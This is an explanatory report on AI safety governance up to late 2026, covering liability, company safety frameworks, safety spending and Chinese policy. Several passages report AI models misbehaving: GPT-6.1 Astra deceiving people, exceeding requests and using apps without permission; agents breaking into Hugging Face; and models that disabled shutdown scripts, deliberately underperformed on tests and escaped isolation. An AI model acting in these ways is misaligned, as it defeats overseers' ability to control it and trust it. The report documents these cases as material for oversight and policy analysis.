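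Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to the first problem. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a common fund, bringing the total to about $16 billion. An insurer could charge careless AI developers more and refuse to cover the worst. It would act much like a licensing office, but with its own money at stake. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to carry such insurance.

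The nuclear scheme is a flawed model because the law caps the industry's liability at $16 billion, less than a sixth of the experts' threshold for a catastrophe. Insurers also have no history of AI disasters on which to base their prices. Since January 2026, they can add generative AI exclusions to standard American business policies, which suggests that some would rather not cover the risk.

Courts could instead make developers pay extra for near misses. The Institute for Law & AI commentary argues that companies should face consequences when a smaller harm suggests that a catastrophe was reasonably likely. In the example above, the company would not have to pay for $450 million of expected harm a year. If it had two near misses a year, extra damages of $225 million for each would restore the missing incentive while the company could still pay. The idea is meant for cases like the Hugging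 Face breach, which did little lasting damage but revealed a serious failure of control. However, a judge would need to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened and defend that estimate on appeal.

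## Have developers made and kept if-then commitments?

Courts act after harm has occurred, and no government licenses frontier models, so developers still set many of their own limits. Bengio and colleagues anticipated this gap and asked major AI companies to fill it with detailed if-then commitments open to independent scrutiny. By December 2026, all the leading American developers had published commitments, but several had later weakened theirs, and outsiders were only beginning to see the evidence behind them.

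### One commitment, piece by piece

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. One of its commitments concerns hacking.

| Part | What the 2025 framework provides |
|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Finding and exploiting security flaws that nobody has yet discovered, known as zero-days |
| Test | OpenAI's own evaluations and expert judgement, with no fixed pass mark |
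| Threshold ("Critical") | The model develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| Promised measure | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards adequate for this level |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can review the decision |

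This is specific by the standards of the field, but it leaves a lot to judgement. The framework doesn't define how many systems are "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. The promised measure has a bigger weakness, because development can resume once OpenAI itself has specified the safeguards.

OpenAI had to apply this commitment in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI took the cautious course of acting before this was confirmed, which put the burden of proof on showing that the model was below the threshold, as the scientists had wanted. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. It also paused internal work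 on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements.

OpenAI continued work that met the safeguards. Anyone who took "halt further development" literally would have expected a broader halt, but OpenAI could reply that it had met its own condition because it had now specified the safeguards. Both readings are reasonable, so it is hard to say whether the company kept its promise.

### The Seoul promises

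Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Four more joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. The companies promised much less on outside scrutiny. They agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by saying that none did.

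By the Paris summit, ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, if xAI's draft counts. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not. In December 2025 METR counted twelve frameworks from the 20 signatories. Public counts have since become less informative, because California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, while companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, such as Mistral, can comply by sending theirs to the AI Office instead.

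Google was the first large signatory to face a public accusation of breaking the Seoul promises. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety report on the model until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its commitment to openness. Google said it had honoured its commitments. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so the accusation was hard to prove.

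### Five frameworks and their revisions

The five companies have built their frameworks differently and have all revised them since the start of 2025.

| Company | What triggers action | Strongest promise | Main revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with biological or chemical weapons; automation of AI research | Regular public risk reports, some with outside review | February 2026: dropped its promise to pause alone |
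| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Halt development at "Critical" until it has specified safeguards | April 2025: dropped persuasion as a tracked risk and added a clause on competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Review a safety case before release | September 2025: added manipulation and expanded its approach to misalignment |
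| Meta | Whether a model could bring about a catastrophic outcome (2025 version) | Stop development at the critical level (2025 version) | April 2026: replaced the framework and added loss of control |
| xAI | Scores on named tests | Keep scores within set limits | August 2025: replaced its draft |

Some revisions made the frameworks stronger. Google DeepMind's now covers more dangers than it did in 2024, and xAI replaced its draft with a framework that includes numerical limits anyone can check. But a detailed commitment can still be weak. xAI's August 2025 framework set the limit for release at a dishonesty rate of less than 50% on a test of whether a model lies under pressure.

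Competition has weakened several of the other commitments. OpenAI may relax its requirements under its 2025 framework if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework had the same effect less openly. It counted a model as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model would no longer qualify once a competitor had released an equally dangerous one.

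If every developer has such a clause, one company's careless release allows all the others to do less for safety. The scientists wanted regulators to encourage a race to the top, but these clauses tie the standard to the least careful company.

Anthropic made the most disputed change. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's earlier commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors pressed ahead.

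Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included this change in a list of complaints about Anthropic's conduct. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed flexibility. He also argued that it had done far more for safety at its own expense in the past year than Calvin's list suggested, citing its support for SB 53 and its strict safeguards against biological misuse.

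Whether it does any good for one developer to pause alone depends on the danger. If a model might help criminals hack hospitals and a rival will soon sell them an equally good one, pausing only gives the hospitals a little more time. But if a model might break out of its developer's own computers during training, stopping the training removes that danger whatever rivals do. Kaplan's argument against pausing alone is much stronger in the first case than in the second, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in both.

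Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, because a test that every new model passes is no longer useful, but a company that revises a threshold as its models approach it will face suspicion. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to apply to the model. Anthropic called the update minor, while Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, said the company had quietly weakened its requirements.

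### When a model reached a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on their commitments when their models first approached a serious threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. In both cases the commitment required extra safeguards and allowed the release.

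The Astra case took more time and computing power. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also built a new monitoring system, which used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

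The framework was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI also cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. It is therefore hard to know whether the threshold alone would have led to a training pause.

OpenAI released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. It was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical for hacking, and only a limited set of organisations initially had access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as OpenAI's model Sol. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the simulation and set the flagging rules.

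On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also used apps without permission, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

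Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly where that bar was. The 2025 framework sets thresholds for three dangers, and deception is not one of them. Anthropic had made a similar decision in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from general release and said its policy had not required this. Thus, two of the most expensive acts of restraint by AI companies in 2026 were not clearly required by the companies' published commitments. The decisions reflect well on the people who made them. But an if-then commitment is supposed to let outsiders know in advance what a company will do, and they can learn little from either decision about what will happen with the next model.

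### Calls to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly that August about whether slowing down was necessary. Days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic argued in the 186-page risk report that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. It also reported that all the frontier companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

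By late September, both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Amodei had by then published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. In November, ABC News reported that his company, Anthropic, was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

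A company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, so Amodei's position isn't necessarily hypocritical. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it was unwilling to pause alone. But his call for a slowdown is not an if-then commitment, because it doesn't specify which ability should trigger the slowdown, how much slower companies should go, or who would check. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than delaying for a fixed period. Her approach is sensible, but it still requires someone to write that standard.

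### What outsiders have found

METR has examined Anthropic's risk reports more closely than any other outsider. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was low. METR also reviewed changes it expected Anthropic to make in response.

A second review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

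The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, this reassurance will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

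By November METR had much deeper access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in its public report that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it conceded that the true figure might be above two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. A threshold is of little use as a warning when the company's best estimate is this close to it and the public can't see how uncertain that estimate is.

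Readers can't check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason from a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company guarding its trade secrets would give the same reason.

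Writing before these two reviews, Cotra doubted that outsiders could verify much yet. Companies don't usually make claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. She thought it was too early to talk about auditing until there were standards to audit against.

Anthropic has at least exposed its reasoning to criticism. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside companies, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI.

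Two organisations rated all five companies in 2025. Eight outside experts graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* on 35 indicators, covering both their conduct and their frameworks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored only the frameworks, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 |
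|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both ratings, but even they do poorly. Neither rating measures how dangerous the companies' models are. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is hardly neutral, although outside experts assign its grades. Both ratings were published before Anthropic decided to drop its pause promise and OpenAI decided to pause training.

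### From promise to legal duty

The 2024 paper proposed that regulators use the best companies' commitments, along with other evidence, to write standards for everyone. SB 53 has since made large developers' frameworks binding in California, and the European Union did something similar through its AI Act and Code of Practice.

California adopted something close to the common minimum in SB 53. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, most of which the leading companies' frameworks already covered, and lets each company decide the content. A company can remove even its strongest promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

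The EU's Code is closer to best practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, include at least one level that the model hasn't reached, and estimate when a future model will reach it. But the companies still choose where to set the levels.

SaferAI's scores give a rough idea of what the scientists' approach could have achieved. Its researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best features of all twelve published frameworks would score 52%, compared with 35% for the best single framework. Regulators who required all those features would have improved on every existing framework, but they would have needed the "other inputs" too to get much more than halfway to what SaferAI considers good practice.

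Making promises enforceable has also given companies a reason to promise less, because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended this document too, as necessary for flexibility.

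Vague wording protects developers in a similar way. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

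## Is a third of AI research spending going to safety?

Developers can't keep promises about dangerous models unless somebody has worked out how to test and control such models. That research competes for money, people and chips with making models more capable. Bengio and colleagues therefore asked major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets to safety and ethical use. The best public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its R&D computing power in one week of July 2026. Anthropic came first or joint first in both 2025 company safety ratings.

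### What counts as safety work

The answer depends largely on what counts as safety spending. A narrow definition covers research whose main purpose is to make advanced AI do what people intend, or to find out whether it is dangerous. A broad definition adds research on bias and on defences against misuse, as well as the cost of operating safeguards.

| Work | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a model's internal workings for signs of deception | Yes | Yes |
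| Developing tests of whether a model could help make a weapon | Yes | Yes |
| Reducing a model's bias against a minority | No | Yes |
| Building defences against AI-written propaganda | No | Yes |
| Running software that watches the company's own agents | No | Yes |
| Training a chatbot to follow instructions | Disputed | Yes |

The last row is the hardest to classify. Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers and then rewarding the model for the kind of answer people prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists this method among the current techniques for aligning AI. The method also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for, so a company could defend counting the expense as either safety or product development.

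The 2024 paper falls between the two definitions. Its nine research areas include bias and defences against misuse, which fits the broad one. But its recommendation covers R&D budgets, and software that monitors agents every day is mostly a running cost rather than R&D. Bengio and colleagues also described one-third as "comparable" to what companies spend on capabilities, which can be true only if a large part of the remaining two-thirds pays for something else, such as product features.

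The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research, wrote its own definition of AI safety research because it found no widely accepted standard.

### Safety's share of published papers

Published papers are easier to count than spending. The 2024 paper cited an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The Georgetown researchers put the share at 2% that spring, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024).

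The newest figure is much higher. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 0.3% of the 2019 papers and 8.3% of the 2026 papers as safety research. Only two of the three conferences had taken place in 2026.

The older estimates covered a far wider range of publications, so safety's share of AI research has not necessarily quadrupled since 2024. The steep trend within the three conferences is better evidence. The definition of safety used here is fairly narrow. It excludes papers on fairness and general reliability, which the 2024 paper's list includes, so a count based on that list would be higher. But the safety category also contains some papers that are only loosely connected to realistic dangers.

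Over the whole period, 657 papers dealt with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, while only nine dealt with control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Some of that gap exists because a lot of safety work is published in reports and blog posts and never submitted to a conference.

The number of papers is also a poor guide to spending. A university group can produce a paper using a few rented chips, and a company can spend millions of dollars on a safety experiment it never publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 count of AI companies' publications, warns that the number of papers may have little to do with the companies' priorities.

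### OpenAI's 20%

On 5 July 2023, three months before the first version of the scientists' paper, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem and said that its work on the safety of current models would be in addition to this.

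The 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promise was less generous than many readers assumed. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and spread the promised 20 evenly over the four years, at five units a year. If its total use started at 100 units in the first year and tripled annually, alignment would get 5% of the total in the first year and less than 0.2% in the fourth (five units of 2,700).

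The team apparently didn't get even that much. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. Managers reviewed each team's allocation every quarter and routinely turned down Superalignment's requests for extra chips between reviews. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year, or 1% a year with nearly everything left to the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

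A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's actual share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Sam Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

OpenAI could argue in its defence that the four years don't end until July 2027, and that computing power used by teams other than Superalignment also counts, since it had said many teams would contribute. Its computing power has grown so much since 2023 that it may well have used the promised amount on alignment by now. Nobody outside the company can tell, because it never published a method of counting or a running total.

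Staff numbers are consistent with the reports about chips. Superalignment had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it. The company had employed roughly 770 people the previous November and had grown since, so the team made up at most about 3% of the staff. That figure excludes safety researchers on other teams, and OpenAI reassigned the 25 within the company. Still, a company would need many teams of that size to get near one-third.

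### One-third of Anthropic's research budget

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published its estimate that safety work used about 6% of AI research computing power. The estimate covers 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. R&D that AI systems carried out themselves used about 12% that week.

The estimate can be combined with the company's accounts, which became public when it filed to sell shares. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Neither figure separates research from the cost of serving customers, so the calculation needs two assumptions.

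| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and personnel | $12.10 billion | Company accounts |
| R&D part | $6.05 billion | **Assumption:** half of each |
| One-third of R&D | $2.02 billion | The scientists' demand |
| Spent on safety | $0.36 billion | **Assumption:** the 6% from one July week applies to all six months, and to pay as well as computing |
| Spent as a share of the demand | 18% | |

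The first assumption affects the dollar amounts but not the final ratio. If R&D took 80% of the spending, one-third of R&D would be $3.23 billion and safety would get $0.58 billion, which is still 18% of that amount.

The second assumption is much shakier. A single week may be unrepresentative, especially if a large training run was under way, and safety researchers may make up far more than 6% of the research staff. But more safety staff alone couldn't bring the share to a third. Computing made up 74% of the $12.10 billion and pay 26%. If R&D spending splits the same way, a company that gave safety 6% of its computing power would spend only about 30% of its R&D budget on safety, even if its entire research staff worked on it.

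To raise safety's share of its R&D budget from 6% to one-third, Anthropic could move about 27% of the budget from other research to safety. Or it could keep spending the same amount on other research and increase the total budget by 41%, with all the new money going to safety.

A broader definition of safety spending would narrow the gap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented but realistic example of a developer that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 4% for other research such as safety, and 4% for classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. If only research counts, safety gets 4 of the 68 percentage points used for research, or 6%. Counting the classifiers raises its share to 8 of 72, or 11%.

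Monitoring could raise the share further. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that this was the overhead for OpenAI's agents, which means monitoring takes about 20 of every 120 units of compute, or 17%. A company that monitored all its research this way and counted the cost as safety spending would be about halfway to the scientists' target of one third without funding any safety experiments. The monitoring may be very valuable, but it applies existing methods, and the scientists wanted money for unsolved problems.

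### Public and foundation money

Public funders have started new programmes, though these are much smaller than the companies' budgets. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers on top of the institute's own operating budget. Canada's safety institute, Anthropic and several other organisations joined as partners. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI among the new contributors.

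Among foundations, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025. Schmidt Sciences, a charity co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million of safety grants the same month. Open Philanthropy has had an outsized role for years. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, researchers credited it in 120 conference papers, compared with ten for the next most credited philanthropic funder.

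These three programmes total less than $100 million, some of it payable over several years. One-third of Anthropic's estimated R&D spending for six months would be more than 20 times as much. Small grants can still do a lot because they support researchers who don't work for the companies they study, and most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from people with no visible link to the established safety organisations and funders.

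The largest philanthropic pledge is difficult to classify. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to "AI resilience" and curing diseases. It gave no deadline and did not say how much would go to each.

The scientists asked public funders to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but funders generally announce sums rather than shares. An agency that spends £300 million a year on AI research would have to put £100 million of it into safety, so a £27 million fund could be generous and still fall well short. On the adoption scale, the funding rates as voluntary. The one-third target rates as no action, because none of the governments or developers discussed here has publicly adopted it.

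### Is a share of spending a sensible target?

Many people who want more safety research would still object to a fixed share, because it measures how much a company spends, not whether its models become safer. A company could meet the target by spending a third of its budget on mediocre work, or by relabeling some product teams as safety teams. There may also be too few experienced safety researchers to use that much money well, at least at first. Nobody knows what the right share is, and the 2024 paper doesn't derive one-third from any estimate of how much research the problem needs.

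Gan (2026) partly answers the last point in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In his economic model, a developer divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Committing to a constant share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research works gives up little compared with the other constant-share rules he tested. The exception is when safety work also makes models more capable, which is the difficulty with training chatbots to follow instructions.

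In Gan's model, the timing of the spending also matters. If a developer shifts computing power from customers to safety early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Those figures depend on his assumptions about how quickly research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. The argument for spending early is more persuasive than the figures, because research can protect people only from models that come after it.

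The main reply to the critics is that auditors can measure a share of spending. Experts can argue for months about whether a safety case is convincing, but a company that spends 6% on safety is clearly below 33% under any reasonable definition. Under the audit scheme that Dean and Larsen propose, companies would log the purpose, user and hours of every job on their chips, and independent auditors would check the records. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, an auditor might not be able to tell a company at 28% from one at 33%, but could easily spot one at 6%.

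Their scheme also avoids part of the definition problem because it would cap capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety. Auditors would only have to decide what counts as capabilities work. A company would gain nothing by relabelling a product team as a safety team if the auditors still classed its work as making models more capable.

Others still want a minimum for safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that developers commit 25% of their computing power to safety once their models reach a set score on an index of AI capabilities, and more after that. This would combine the spending demand with the automatic triggers in the 2024 paper. The 25% figure comes from a comparison with safety costs at nuclear power plants, so it is hardly better founded than one-third.

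Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to have outside evaluators monitor figures such as its allocation of computing power. The evaluators would need to see which projects Anthropic had classed as safety and check that its definition stayed the same from one report to the next. Otherwise, reclassifying projects could double the 6% figure without any change in the research.

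## Has China taken up the recommendations its scientists signed?

The 2024 paper has 25 authors, four of whom work at Chinese universities, and many other Chinese scientists and executives have signed statements with similar demands. By December 2026 the Chinese government had included many of their fears in official guidance, such as AI that deceives its testers or improves itself beyond human control. But its binding rules still mainly covered services offered to the public and the content those services produce.

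### The four authors

Andrew Yao is China's only Turing Award winner and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025). He runs Tsinghua University's College of AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Gao Qiqi is a political scientist, now at Fudan University.

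Xue Lan has the closest government ties of the four. He directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and in 2019 the science ministry made him chair of its national expert committee on AI governance. Officials can consult all four men, but none of them has the authority to issue rules.

Tsinghua's public policy school reprinted the paper by Bengio and colleagues with a Chinese translation. The translator left out the demands for whistleblower protection and incident reporting and, in the passage on exceptionally capable systems, replaced "license" with a verb that means "manage". These changes may just be loose translation, since the school printed the English alongside the Chinese, but an official who read only the Chinese would have seen weaker demands.

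### What the International Dialogues asked for

Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. The demands became more specific over five meetings.

| Meeting | Main additions |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration, audits, and proof to regulators that a model won't cross red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A list of the red lines |
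| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements for AI emergencies; research on how to verify safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring; an international body to help verify red lines |
| London, April 2026 | Legally binding thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release |

Besides academics, the Chinese signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research, who signed in Beijing, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, who signed in Shanghai. After both meetings the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" in Beijing, according to IDAIS. The organisers have an interest in reporting a warm reception, and enthusiasm in a private meeting did not commit anyone to adopting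 the proposals.

The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, is the most practical. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities that states have. They wanted each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models for hacking and biological misuse. They also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to the most capable hacking models and to check other users' identities. For biology, they proposed graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

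The signatories paid particular attention to open-weight models, which makes the statement especially relevant to China, where leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models. One proposal was to filter dangerous biological information out of the training data. The signatories thought this might slow the spread of such knowledge but wouldn't be enough for long.

### Official guidance

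The most detailed official response is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has revised every September since 2024. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI.

The 2024 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework already covered frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported. Concordia is a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so it has a stake in what it reports. In 2025 the committee, TC260, added five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

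TC260 was much more alarmed in the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee wrote that AI had begun to show accelerating self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that improvement would escape their control. It listed models that acquire system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It also described models that had disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed in tests, and broken out of isolation into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The committee named no company, but the last case closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

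TC260 also called for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. But on the same page it described promoting AI innovation as the first priority, and it later counted foreign export controls among the safety risks.

The framework counts as voluntary on the adoption scale. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said it isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

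### Statements from the top

In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition among countries over AI could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. President Xi Jinping went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

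In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically from AI. She said he may not have meant what safety researchers mean by the term. "Control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal used a broad definition that included preserving human judgement. Xi also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, which is hard to reconcile with strict control.

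### What the law requires

China's strongest AI rules are older than the scientists' paper. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI have required a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company tests its model against a bank of questions, the provincial cyberspace office runs its own tests, and the service can launch once the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the filing. Regulators can also order a company to suspend a service.

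China's measures require government testing before a model's release, a legal requirement the United States still doesn't have. But they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so a developer could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without ever having to file.

Later changes have required little more of frontier developers. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article promising state support for AI research and stronger risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the revised law introduced no new legal requirements on AI. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but left it out in 2025. Scholars have published their own drafts, but these aren't government bills.

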